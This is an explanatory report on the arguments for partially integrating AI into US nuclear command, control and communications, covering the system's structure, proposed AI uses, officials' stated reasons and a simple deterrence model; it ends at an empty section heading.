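# The case for partial AI integration into US nuclear command, control and communications as a way to strengthen deterrence

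## What is nuclear command and control, and where would AI fit?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links that a government uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders to its nuclear forces. The United States built its NC3 piece by piece during the Cold War. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites some estimates that it includes about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. United States Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear operations, runs the system, and the Defense Department is now replacing much of the equipment. Senior officers want the new system to use artificial intelligence (AI) for sensing, analysis, planning, communications and cyber defence, while humans keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. Supporters argue that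 this partial integration would strengthen deterrence.

### What the system is for

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Between nuclear powers, that loss would come from retaliation, so the threat works only if the adversary believes that retaliation would follow even a well-executed surprise attack. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack is called a second-strike capability. The United States spreads its weapons across land-based missiles, submarines and bombers (the "triad") partly to secure this capability, since a single attack is unlikely to destroy all three. But a surviving submarine cannot deter an adversary if the President's orders cannot reach it. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) explains that this is why many officials call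 NC3 the "fourth leg" of the triad. The primer is one of three that the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, published on the subject in 2025 and 2026.

Strategic stability means that no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first, or to build up its forces for fear of a first strike. States can wait in a crisis as long as they trust their ability to retaliate. If a state begins to doubt that ability because its missiles or command system look vulnerable, it has a reason to fire before it loses the chance. Improving one side's command system can therefore calm or aggravate a crisis, depending on what the other side thinks the improvement is for.

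Launch under attack means ordering retaliation after sensors have detected an attack but before the incoming warheads arrive. The option exists because an attack might destroy missiles in their silos or cripple the command system itself. Some analysts estimate that the President would have under ten minutes to decide. The President could also respond later, because bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis and submarines might well survive an attack. The Congressional Research Service reports in a separate brief on launch authority that analysts disagree about whether to keep the option of launching under attack. Critics think the time pressure could start a war by accident. Defenders reply that the choice between a prompt and a later response gives the President more flexibility, and that this flexibility itself deters attack.

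The same brief describes how the President, who has sole authority to use nuclear weapons, would order their use. After warning of an attack or anomalous event, the President would join an emergency conference with the defense secretary and the most senior military officers, who would assess the threat and explain the options. The President could choose a prepared plan from the "football", a briefcase that a military aide keeps nearby, or ask STRATCOM to prepare another if time allowed. After proving their identity with codes from a personal card, the President would send the order to the Pentagon and STRATCOM. Doubts about the order's legality might lead to consultation and changes, but neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order.

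So one person makes the decision, based on whatever other people and their machines have presented in the preceding minutes. Most proposed uses of AI concern that material.

### Detect, Decide, Direct

*Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton* (2025), the STRATCOM commander's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, divides NC3 into three components: Detect, Decide and Direct.

Detection starts with the satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System, which pick up the heat of a rising missile's exhaust within minutes of launch. Ground-based radars in places including Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missile in mid-flight. A system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment combines these data with readings from sensors that detect nuclear explosions to establish whether an attack is under way against North America or against US assets or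 allies. It relies on "dual phenomenology", the use of two independent sources based on different physics, such as infrared and radar. According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, the system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Cotton's Detect component also includes intelligence sources and the status of America's own forces.

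Decide consists of the places and connections that let the President, advisers and commanders confer. The National Military Command Center in the Pentagon is the main hub, and STRATCOM has its own operations centre at its headquarters near Omaha, Nebraska. In case an attack destroys the command centres on the ground, the Air Force flies the E-4B, a modified Boeing 747 from which the President and the Secretary of Defense could run a war. Cotton said this component is meant to give leaders "sufficient time to consider options". Through it, the military is trying to enlarge what it calls "decision space", meaning the time, information and options a leader has before having to choose.

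The direct function carries out the order. STRATCOM sends coded instructions, called emergency action messages, to missile silos, submarines and bombers. These can travel by land line, by radio or through the Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites, which are hardened for use in a nuclear war. Submerged submarines are difficult to reach, so shore-based transmitters and E-6B Mercury aircraft relay messages to them. The E-6B can also transmit launch commands to the land-based missiles. Crews check that a message is authentic before acting on it, and most US weapons have electronic locks, called permissive action links, that prevent arming without the right code.

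Everything in this chain has to satisfy what specialists call the always/never rule. A properly authorised order must always get through, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without the President's authority. These demands conflict, because a link that passes messages more readily may pass a false one, while a stricter check may hold up a real order in the few minutes when it matters. The same trade-off applies to any AI tool placed in the chain.

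### Why the system is being replaced

The plainest reason is the system's age. NC3 last received a major upgrade in the 1980s, and after the Cold War the Pentagon turned to counterterrorism and put off further work. Cortino and Murphy report that people often describe NC3 as a "patchwork" that different parts of the military built for different missions and never designed as a whole. Many components began as analogue technology. The threats have also changed. Hays (2026), in the Federation of American Scientists report *On the Precipice*, points to Chinese and Russian weapons that could attack satellites, to hypersonic missiles, and to regional nuclear crises that the system's 1960s architects did not plan for.

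The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that sustaining and modernising NC3 would cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. New satellites will take over missile warning and protected communications. The E-4C will replace the E-4B, though Cortino and Murphy do not expect it to be operational before the mid to late 2030s. Another new aircraft, the E-130J, will take over the relay to submarines.

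Modernisation matters for AI because AI software needs digital data and networks, which the old equipment often could not supply. Modernisation also exposes the system to forms of cyberattack that analogue hardware did not face. Much of the design was still open when Cotton testified in March 2025. STRATCOM had published three documents in the previous year defining needs for the next generation of NC3, and expected to publish six more in the 2025 fiscal year. This is therefore an unusually good time to argue for including AI in the system or keeping it out of some parts.

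### Rules, learned patterns and language models

NC3 has used automation, or even "AI", for decades, as people on both sides of this debate point out. But "AI" covers several different technologies, so this history settles less of the debate than it appears to.

Older automation follows rules that engineers wrote, such as raising an alert if a heat source passes a set threshold or an object follows a ballistic path. Hays traces it to the 1950s, when the SAGE air-defence network used large computers to process radar data and guide interceptors. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System then filtered cluttered radar returns automatically, and by the 1970s satellites were using automated recognition of infrared signatures to distinguish missile plumes from the background. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, call such systems deterministic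 because the same input always produces the same output. Nuclear planners have preferred them because engineers can read the rules and test what they produce.

In machine learning, by contrast, engineers supply examples, such as thousands of labelled satellite images, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal values until its answers fit the examples. This is useful when nobody can write down the rule, as in telling a missile launcher from a lorry in a blurred photograph. But the model may fail on cases unlike its examples, and may need retraining when the world changes. A trained model with fixed values can still be deterministic, in the strict sense that the same input always gives the same output, but it has no rule that engineers can read. Mishra and Reiner mix the two approaches when they describe expert systems, which apply human expertise through rules, as both deterministic and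 improving with experience. A system that improves with experience may give a different answer next year, so a certificate of its behaviour would eventually go out of date.

Large language models, a recent branch of machine learning, learn from enormous amounts of text and can summarise reports, answer questions and draft plans on almost any subject. That breadth makes them attractive for staff work but hard to test, because nobody can list in advance everything an officer might ask. Mishra and Reiner report that the AI now going into NC3 is still mostly narrow, with each tool confined to a specific task.

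Saltini and colleagues note that OpenAI has given researchers at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories access to its reasoning models, and that Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration to evaluate a Claude model in the nuclear domain. From these and other developments, they conclude that cutting-edge AI is very likely being integrated into NC3. The laboratory partnerships seem to be weak evidence for that, because the laboratories do research and look after warheads, while STRATCOM runs NC3. The companies' stated purposes were also research, nuclear security and risk assessment.

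### Possible uses, from remote to close

The possible uses differ mainly in how many people handle a tool's output before the President makes a choice, and in how long those people have to catch a mistake. Public evidence about all of these uses is limited because much of NC3 is secret. Saltini and colleagues say they inferred part of their account from official hints and open literature.

**Predicting maintenance needs** is the use of AI furthest from a launch decision. A model studies past failures and flags a radar component or generator that is likely to break. If the model is wrong, a technician replaces a working part or an operator temporarily loses a sensor, and NC3 has backups for a lost sensor. Mishra and Reiner list predictive maintenance among the current uses of AI in NC3 but don't name a specific system.

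AI could also help **defend networks** by learning what normal traffic looks like and flagging intrusions. This use has some of the firmest official backing. Cotton called for "tailored incorporation" of AI and machine learning in NC3 cybersecurity, and STRATCOM is leading a pilot programme, ordered by Congress, to improve monitoring of NC3 networks. Cotton did not describe the pilot as an AI system, so the public record shows only an intention to use AI here. A tool that only alerts an analyst is far from any launch decision, but one that disconnects a suspect network by itself could cut off a command post.

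**Analysing intelligence** covers software that searches satellite images for missile launchers or reads intercepted messages and diplomatic reports for signs of rising tension. The Defense Department has used AI on imagery since it launched Project Maven in 2017, but this doesn't confirm that it uses the technique in NC3. Mishra and Reiner write that language-processing tools "could be and often are applied" in the nuclear context, again without naming one. Analysts have days to question a result in peacetime, but in a crisis it might reach the President's advisers within the hour, so where this use falls on the scale depends on the situation.

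**Tracking forces** covers both America's own nuclear forces and an adversary's. Automated systems already report the readiness of American forces, according to Saltini and colleagues, and adding machine learning there would be a minor change. Following an adversary's mobile missiles and submarines matters more, because the adversary relies on those weapons for its own second strike. Mishra and Reiner describe image-recognition software as already monitoring such forces in real time, but the source they cite concerns open-source tools for watching submarines, which fall well short of a command system that tracks them at sea.

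**Fusing sensor data** is close to the decision because it produces the warning itself. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) points out that today's early-warning systems are semi-automated, and AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. The best public example is Pathfinder, a tool at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. It combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that were previously in separate systems, so that operators see one picture and assess threats faster. Mishra and Reiner take this from a 2021 news report, and Pathfinder is the only system connected with NC3 that they name. Public sources do not establish whether machine learning has any part in the formal declaration that a nuclear attack is under way. Hays says the military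 is exploring the use of AI to separate real threats from space debris or solar reflections, and cites Missile Defense Agency experiments on telling missile trajectories apart. Admiral Richard Correll, who now commands STRATCOM, has likewise said that the military still needs to fuse space sensors and intelligence (GovCIO Media, *Stratcom Commander*).

**Drafting options** is the use that comes closest to the President's decision. Saltini and colleagues report that STRATCOM and NORAD already have software that shows leaders their choices and the consequences under time pressure. They expect AI to go much further, recommending courses of action within moments and continuously generating and re-ranking strike options as new intelligence arrives. They base this partly on the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy, which lists "adaptive nuclear planning"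 among the essential functions of NC3. Planning can be adaptive without machine learning, so this remains a proposal. Hays also suggests a near-real-time wargame that would simulate how an adversary might react to each American move. Few people would be able to check the output of such tools before it reached the President, and they would have only minutes to do so. The software would also influence which options the President saw, and in what order.

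**Routing messages** comes after the decision. If jamming, cyberattack or nuclear explosions knock out some links, a model could find a path through the remaining ones faster than any human operator. Saltini and colleagues think existing communications are "ripe" for this, and Hays points to research on autonomous network defence by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. No public source names such a tool in use for nuclear orders. A router handles the order itself, at the point where the always/never rule leaves the least room for error, so it is not harmless just because it doesn't choose a target or an option.

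### Where "partial" ends

Partial integration would leave humans to choose a launch option, authenticate the order and release the weapon. Software may already help with the mechanics around those acts. For instance, pre-programmed systems compose the emergency action message once a human has decided.

Official language supports this boundary but does not define it very precisely. Cotton promised a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions, repeating the 2022 posture review. Read literally, "informing" covers both a model that fuses radar and infrared data and one that ranks strike options, so a human must take some positive step in the use of each. Neither the testimony nor the quoted policy specifies what that step would be. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated that AI "should not compromise the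 integrity of nuclear safeguards", and listed among them the validation of orders and the principle that execution requires positive human actions. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a policy statement, and it does not ban any particular tool.

Authentication is the hardest use of AI to classify. Hays suggests that AI could help verify orders and detect anomalies at the final stage, where permissive action links lock the weapons. Such a tool would not change the President's decision and might well catch a forged order, but it could also reject a genuine one. Hays observes that the designers of these locks deliberately slowed the process to leave room for human oversight, and that AI built for speed may work against that. If a model's output can unlock or block a weapon without human action, the model is doing more than decision support.

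AI may also enter NC3 through equipment shared with conventional forces. The Pentagon is building AI into networks for conventional war, notably Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which aims to connect sensors and weapons across all the services, and the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System. Hays describes the joint network as focused on conventional operations and notes that the Air Force has not formally incorporated its own system into nuclear operations. But most NC3 systems serve both conventional and nuclear missions, which specialists call entanglement. A model that the Air Force or Navy installs on a shared sensor or data link for conventional use could end up feeding nuclear warning as well, without anyone separately deciding to put AI into NC3.

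## Who argues for partial integration, and on what grounds?

Most people who argue for partial integration run America's nuclear forces or buy equipment for them. They have made the case piecemeal in speeches, panels and testimony, changing the emphasis to suit the audience.

General Anthony Cotton led STRATCOM from December 2022 to December 2025. In an October 2024 speech to the people who build and run the military's intelligence networks, he said that advanced AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture" (Cotton, 2024, *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*). Decision advantage is military shorthand for making better and faster decisions than an opponent.

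Some people took the speech as a call for AI to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Three weeks later, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Cotton replied that this was "absolutely not what I said". According to the transcript, U.S. Strategic Command's *Modernizing the Whole Nuclear Enterprise* (2024), he wanted AI to help an overloaded staff get through its work. He promised that the command would never have a "WOPR", the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

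Air Force and Space Force officers discussed the subject on a symposium panel in March 2025, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). Major General Ty Neuman was head of plans and requirements at Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the bombers, the land-based missiles and about 68% of NC3 systems. Colonel Ryan Rose was from Space Systems Command, which buys military satellites.

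Admiral Richard Correll, previously Cotton's deputy, took over STRATCOM in December 2025 and spoke of using "data advantage, for decision advantage". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* treats this as a continuation of Cotton's push. In his March 2026 posture statement to Congress, Correll called AI "integral" to STRATCOM's mission. In August, at the annual conference where Cotton had spoken in 2024, he said AI could bring a "possibly existential advantage".

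Some analysts outside government agree. Peters (2026), for example, in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, would use AI to study how a crisis might escalate. All of these advocates would leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to a human, unlike the few writers who want an American "dead hand" that retaliates automatically.

The officers give at least six reasons, often several in one sentence. Some concern deterrence and imply that an adversary would behave differently if the United States had the AI. Others concern efficiency and imply only that STRATCOM would do its present work with less time or labour. Cotton's remark at CSIS that the adversary has "51% of a deterrence vote" helps distinguish the two. An improvement that no adversary would notice can't deter anyone directly, although it may still be worth having.

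### More data than the staff can use

Cotton's simplest argument is that STRATCOM has more data than its people have the capacity to use. He told CSIS that AI could help the command save "the terabytes of data that would otherwise hit the floor", such as intelligence and surveillance products, reports on the status of American forces, and material for the planning staff. He compared refusing this kind of help to moving the command into a building with rotary phones.

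Cotton was explicitly arguing for efficiency. His interviewer, Kari Bingen of CSIS, agreed that much of STRATCOM's work is mundane, labour-intensive and far removed from any decision to launch nuclear weapons. In the Omaha speech, Cotton also said he wanted staff to stop entering data by hand wherever possible and let machines analyse and display it. An adversary would have no obvious way to know whether STRATCOM had made these changes.

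Correll has since made a stronger claim, saying in August 2026, according to GovCIO Media, that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would, which would give intelligence agencies more time to warn leaders. If he is right, the President would benefit as well as the staff, because a President who learns early that a rival is dispersing its missiles can reinforce an ally or send a private warning while the rival can still be deterred.

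### Speed, from planning to the final order

Cotton's best example of speed is a President asking for something that STRATCOM has not already planned. Cotton suggested that he would currently have to tell the President he would respond in "a couple of hours". He would much rather ask for a couple of minutes and then return with some options. Correll describes similar tools at the strategic level, including wargaming systems that could quickly model missions to support leaders' goals.

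Neuman called speed "probably the most critical thing". The new digital NC3 will carry far more data than the old equipment did, and he thinks the military has to exploit how fast machines can process it. He also wants AI to find the fastest and most secure route for orders from the decision-maker to the "shooter", meaning the bomber, missile or submarine crew, because a human operator could not tell which path was safe with signals going in "100 different directions", some of them compromised.

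Faster planning is only an efficiency gain unless an adversary has been counting on the delay, for example by expecting the President to have only a few prepared options, all of them too large to use. Faster routing affects deterrence more directly. An adversary that hopes to cut the President off from the submarines has less reason to expect success if orders can be sent by another route. Neuman did not say this explicitly, but Cotton had stated the general principle in Omaha. He said that adversaries are persuaded not to act because they know the United States will always be able to communicate with and command its forces.

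### Old equipment and the people who maintain it

The officers nearly always mention the age of the system. At CSIS, Cotton compared it with a car. A modern car diagnoses many of its own faults, while the owner of a 1960s model has to know about points, plugs and condensers. A 1960s weapon system likewise puts a heavy burden on its crews, and Cotton said the same was true of NC3.

Rose said AI could look for trends in historical data, predict when a system will need maintenance, and help the military plan upgrades to reduce unexpected interruptions. Rose thought trends in cybersecurity data and signs of what adversaries are doing could also be useful to decision-makers. Cotton had called cybersecurity the "linchpin" of the whole effort and wanted the military to add it to old systems as well as build it into new ones.

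The argument for predictive maintenance is also about efficiency, though maintenance could help deterrence if it makes the system break down less often in a crisis. Cyber defence bears more directly on deterrence, because an adversary that expects to break into NC3 may think it can prevent retaliation.

But age alone explains only why the military has to buy new equipment, not why that equipment should contain AI. Before his confirmation, Correll promised to explore "all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" for NC3, repeating a phrase of Cotton's, in his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. He did not mention AI in that answer. The argument from age seems to be mostly about timing, since the Pentagon is rebuilding the system anyway.

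### Several nuclear rivals at once

Cotton opened the Omaha speech by saying that the United States faces two nuclear "near-peer" adversaries for the first time. He expected China to have 1,000 warheads by 2030, described Russia's arsenal as the largest and most diverse in the world, and also listed North Korea's growing force and Iran as threats. At CSIS he pointed out that the programme to replace American missiles, submarines and bombers was based on the world of 2010. STRATCOM now has to judge whether its forces could hold two major adversaries and third parties at risk.

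In his written answers to the Senate, Correll named "coordinated aggression" by the rivals as the major challenge for the command. In August 2026 he also listed the new delivery systems that rivals are building, including hypersonic gliders and weapons that can attack from orbit. He said these weapons make it more important to integrate warning systems and share data across classification levels.

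This is a deterrence argument because the aim is to persuade several states at once that an attack would fail or do them more harm than good. The officers say less about why AI is the answer. The reason seems to be that STRATCOM has more to keep track of. It has to watch more forces and prepare for more combinations of opponents, and a plan for one opponent has to leave enough weapons to deter the others. A staff that could manage this for the Soviet Union alone might not manage it for three or four countries. On this reading, having more rivals makes the arguments about volume and speed more urgent but doesn't add a separate way for AI to deter attacks.

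### Rivals who are adopting AI too

The competitive argument is the most emphatic. Neuman told the 2025 panel that if the military didn't consider AI, "then we're going to lose". Cotton said that the United States was ahead of its adversaries in AI and had to "maintain and expand that lead". GovCIO Media reported that Correll went further in August 2026, arguing that the first country to make full and responsible use of AI, from its sensors and planning to its supply lines and command systems, will gain "a profound, possibly existential advantage". His list covers most of what a military does, and nuclear command is only one part of it.

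According to Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026), Correll also warned that adversaries could use advanced AI for cyber operations, convincing disinformation, or targeting "in ways that compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks". He expects them to try to distort what American leaders see and to slow their decisions. The United States would then need better tools just to keep the time and information it has now.

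Both versions are about deterrence. Cotton explained the first by saying that technological superiority "creates uncertainty in the calculus of our adversaries" and so enhances deterrence. Earlier in the same speech, he had said that adversaries hold back because they are certain that American command and control will survive. The two statements are compatible if an adversary should feel sure that the President's orders will get through, but unsure whether its own attack would work. The officers don't draw this distinction, but it matters because more uncertainty may not always help the side that creates it.

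### Planning conventional and nuclear forces together

Cotton tied his last reason most explicitly to deterrence. He said in Omaha that superiority in information technology and AI allows "a more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities, strengthening deterrence". Conventional-nuclear integration means planning the two kinds of force together, on the assumption that a conventional war with Russia or China would be fought under the threat of nuclear use.

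At CSIS he said the purpose is for American commanders to prevent a conflict or, if one starts anyway, to fight it without pushing the other side across the nuclear threshold. This involves most of the military, because STRATCOM's bombers support regional commanders in the Middle East, Europe and Asia, and allies without nuclear weapons can contribute tankers or transport aircraft. In his answers to the Senate, Correll added conventional hypersonic missiles, which could quickly hit distant and well-defended targets without a nuclear weapon.

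Here, AI would combine data that different commands now hold separately. Cotton said that no command will act alone in future conflicts, so data has to flow freely and securely among them. He also expected AI to help the United States share information with allies and present a united front. However, he told CSIS that the United States does not currently share the NC3 system itself with allies, so this benefit would have to come mainly through conventional forces.

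An adversary could notice this kind of integration, for example in exercises that combine bombers, allied tankers and conventional missiles, but would find it harder to tell how much of the improvement came from AI.

### The risks that Cotton conceded

In the Omaha speech, Cotton said that the military had to balance the advantages of AI against its risks and unintended consequences. He called for research on three problems, including the "cascading effects of AI models", which presumably means that an error in one model's output could pass into the next model and grow, and "emergent and unexpected behaviors", the things a model does that its developers neither intended nor predicted.

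The remaining problem was the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". By including it, Cotton, the STRATCOM commander, acknowledged that AI might influence a nuclear decision through a tool that nobody thought of as part of nuclear command, such as a program that summarises intelligence for a regional headquarters. He wanted everyone who uses these tools to understand them well enough to notice when they go wrong.

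He also warned that without common, trusted data, senior leaders might lack information they need or receive information that is contradictory or disjointed. Neuman said on the 2025 panel that AI is only as good as the data it receives, and that users cannot tell from the output whether someone has corrupted that data. This was his main reason for keeping a human in the loop. Rose thought that thorough testing, validation and oversight could reduce the risks.

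In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024), Chris Adams of the defense contractor Northrop Grumman also said the military should introduce new NC3 systems incrementally, like a child on a playground who grabs the next ring before letting go of the last one.

Cotton's list covers how the software might go wrong. It does not include the possibility that the software works well and frightens a rival.

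### How far integration has gone

The officers mostly describe future uses of AI. Cotton said in 2024 that STRATCOM was "developing" AI-enabled decision-support tools, and that he had been among the first commanders at his level to set written rules for his staff's use of AI. He did not announce that any such tool was in use for nuclear command.

Defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. In June 2026, they said in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear operations were one of many concerns for the Pentagon and were "clearly taking a back seat". They said that some work continued, such as on NC3 cybersecurity, but that the department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and back-office business, and had already used AI for intelligence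 and planning in the war with Iran.

This seems to conflict with a posture statement from three months earlier, in which STRATCOM's commander called AI "integral" to the command's mission, but that mission extends beyond NC3. Correll's answers to the Senate list six responsibilities: nuclear operations, NC3, strategic deterrence, global strike (which includes conventional weapons), operations in the electromagnetic spectrum, and missile threat assessment. Much of this work is planning and intelligence analysis, where Scharre and Depp say the Pentagon is putting its effort. AI could therefore be integral to STRATCOM's daily work while the systems that warn of an attack and carry the President's orders contain very little of it.

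The commander also had good reason to describe AI as central in the posture statement, which went to Congress two months after the Pentagon released its AI strategy in January 2026. That strategy requires the department to integrate AI across all military functions, according to *Pentagon Reveals New AI 'Acceleration' Strategy* (Machi, 2026). Scharre and Depp were answering a different question, about which uses come first.

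The department-wide push could still reach nuclear work indirectly. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) mentions a plan to put commercial language models such as Grok on classified and unclassified military networks. Nuclear planners who use those networks may then have access to a general-purpose model, which would be an example of the indirect integration that Cotton wanted researchers to study.

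Data remains the main practical obstacle. Cotton said in 2024 that STRATCOM still had "a long way to go" before it could fully use its own data, because the formats differed and new software took a long time to get permission to operate. Press coverage made his emphasis on data easy to miss. Both Air & Space Forces Magazine and Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* (2024) quoted him as saying that a human in the loop would "maximize the adoption" of AI. In STRATCOM's transcript, that phrase instead begins a new sentence, which says that the command must become "data-centric" to maximise adoption. The transcript's punctuation fits better, since Cotton went on to list goals for data. Nearly two years later, GovCIO Media reported similar complaints from Correll, who said that individual agencies and commands still kept intelligence data to themselves,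 that promising programmes often failed to mature, and that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in deploying new technology.

Official activity since that speech is consistent with this view. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies for AI software to combine radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026) says present tools struggle to tell closely spaced objects apart and to keep their models of threats current. New data would have to reach the operator's screen within five seconds, and ideally within two. The software would normally take in 20 to 30 megabytes a minute but must also handle bursts of 5 gigabytes, around 200 times as much. The Pentagon wants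 each result to include a confidence score and a record of sources, and the software to feed automated command systems as well as human operators. Companies had until 24 September to respond, so the military was still seeking this capability a month after Correll's speech.

Missile defence may bring AI closer to nuclear warning before any nuclear programme does. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026) reported in September that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield. Correll had told the Senate a year earlier that STRATCOM and Space Command were working together on Golden Dome's requirements, including those for the integrated system that warns of a nuclear attack. He also favoured adding data from non-traditional sensors to make that system's warnings more accurate. If Golden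 Dome and nuclear warning share sensors and software, AI that the Pentagon buys for missile defence could also help warn the President of an attack.

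## How would better intelligence processing strengthen deterrence?

Advocates usually state the link between AI and deterrence in a sentence. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), for instance, argues that well-implemented AI could improve early warning and make second-strike forces more resilient, and that both "would strengthen deterrence". That may be right, but software that sorts satellite images has no direct effect on leaders in Moscow or Beijing. It would strengthen deterrence only through several intermediate steps, any of which could fail.

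### From data to restraint

Hays illustrates the steps with a hypothetical crisis in the Baltic, in which no one has fired yet. Russia disperses its mobile missiles and moves nuclear-capable aircraft closer to the front. Intruders probe NATO's networks, and American satellites detect heat signatures that might mean missile crews are preparing to launch.

AI would let analysts get through more of the images, intercepted messages and sensor readings that arrive in a crisis. This helps only if the information they need is in the data and nobody has had time to find it. If Russia's intentions are unclear because its leaders haven't decided what to do, more processing won't clarify them.

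To strengthen deterrence, the extra analysis has to produce earlier or clearer warning. Hruby and Miller's 2021 paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, identifies two main benefits: faster fusion of sensor data, and perhaps the ability to tell nuclear missiles from conventional ones or decoys. For example, software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known launches from the same place. Hays adds that clearer warning would let more people confer for longer before the President decides. These benefits depend on the tool being accurate and on leaders using any time it saves to deliberate, and neither is certain.

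Better warning helps the President only if there are better options for responding to it. Adaptive planning, as Hays describes it, offers limited responses, strikes on the enemy's forces and "calibrated signals of resolve", so that the President doesn't have to choose between a full-scale exchange and nothing. AI might draft and compare such options faster. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* gives the example of a commander responding to a Chinese nuclear strike who asks a model which American strike would most likely end the conflict. This would help only if the model's forecasts were sound and American forces could carry out the chosen option. Hruby and Miller doubt that this step needs AI, since ordinary simulations can do the sophisticated work of calculating blast and radiation for a given target and weather.

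A response also becomes more certain if the President's orders are more likely to get through. AI could help by defending networks and rerouting messages. Hays suggests that it could also speed up finding out which American forces and links had survived a first strike. But the software must not give attackers a new way in. Hruby and Miller warn that an adversary could corrupt an AI system's training data or subvert its algorithms.

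Finally, the adversary has to know about the improvement, believe in it, and think it matters for the attack it has in mind. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, says deterrence rests "first and foremost on an adversary's perception". Hruby and Miller likewise consider perceptions "as important as ground truth" in cyber defence. Secrecy makes it hard to change those perceptions. STRATCOM can announce that AI has made its networks safer, but the evidence that would convince a sceptical rival might also show the rival how to attack them. A rival might even conclude, rightly or wrongly, that AI has made the system easier to hack, and so think retaliation less likely than before.

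In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue that cyber operations against NC3 during a nuclear crisis can undermine deterrence and make war more likely. A state that has secretly broken into its opponent's command system may doubt threats that the opponent still thinks are credible. Announcing a better system would not make those threats more convincing to a state that believed it already had access.

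Some benefits don't depend on the whole chain. A more robust communications network can deter an attack without better warning or planning, as long as the adversary believes the network is robust. But the argument that better intelligence processing leads to restraint depends on every step. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time.

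### How much certainty does deterrence need?

A simple model shows when a more certain response would change an adversary's decision. Suppose the adversary gains G from an attack if the United States does not retaliate, and loses C if it does. The adversary puts the chance of retaliation at q. On average, it expects the attack to be worth:

(1 − q) × G − q × C

The attack is unattractive when this is negative, which happens when q exceeds G/(G + C). The two cases below use illustrative numbers, not estimates.

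Suppose that for a full-scale nuclear attack on the United States, G is 10 and C is 1,000. The threshold is then 10/1,010, or about 1%. If AI improves NC3 enough to raise q from 95% to 99%, the adversary's expected loss grows from about 950 to about 990, but it is deterred in both cases. At 95%, the attack would be worthwhile only if the adversary valued the gain at more than 19 times the loss.

In a limited regional strike, perhaps one nuclear weapon against a base or a fleet, G might still be 10 but C only 30, because any American response would probably be limited too. The threshold would then be 25%. If the adversary puts q, the chance of a response, at 15% because it thinks the President would have only options that are too large or too slow, the attack is worth +4. If better planning raises q to 35%, the attack is worth −4, and the adversary should hold back.

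The limited case resembles the problem the United States faced over West Berlin. The Soviet Union challenged the city's status in late 1958, and the strategist Thomas Schelling assumed that an early American threat of all-out nuclear war would not be credible enough to protect it, according to *Book Review Roundtable The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later*. The United States had plenty of weapons, but the Soviet Union had reason to doubt that a President would use them over Berlin.

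Even in the limited case, an improvement matters only if it raises q above the threshold. Raising q from 30% to 50% would change nothing. But the United States doesn't know exactly how an adversary values gains and losses, so some margin above the threshold is useful. That margin is worth more when q starts near the threshold than when it starts at 95%.

Another assumption of the model is that the adversary loses nothing by holding back. A leader who is losing a conventional war may expect to lose more by showing restraint. If that loss is 10, the threshold for the limited strike doubles to 50%, while the threshold for the full-scale attack rises only to about 2%. A leader who expects an American first strike could see a far larger loss in waiting, so an AI system that made a rival fear such a strike might cancel out its own benefit to deterrence.

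A more basic objection is that the inequality treats the decision to attack as a bet on the odds, without explaining what political aim would be worth 10 to anyone. *Politically Unthinkable* criticises nuclear-use scenarios for ignoring the record of real wars and crises involving nuclear states, using the Soviet "first strike" scenario as its case study. The model does show how much a leader who did think this way would have to doubt retaliation before that doubt affected the decision.

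### Doubts about ability and doubts about will

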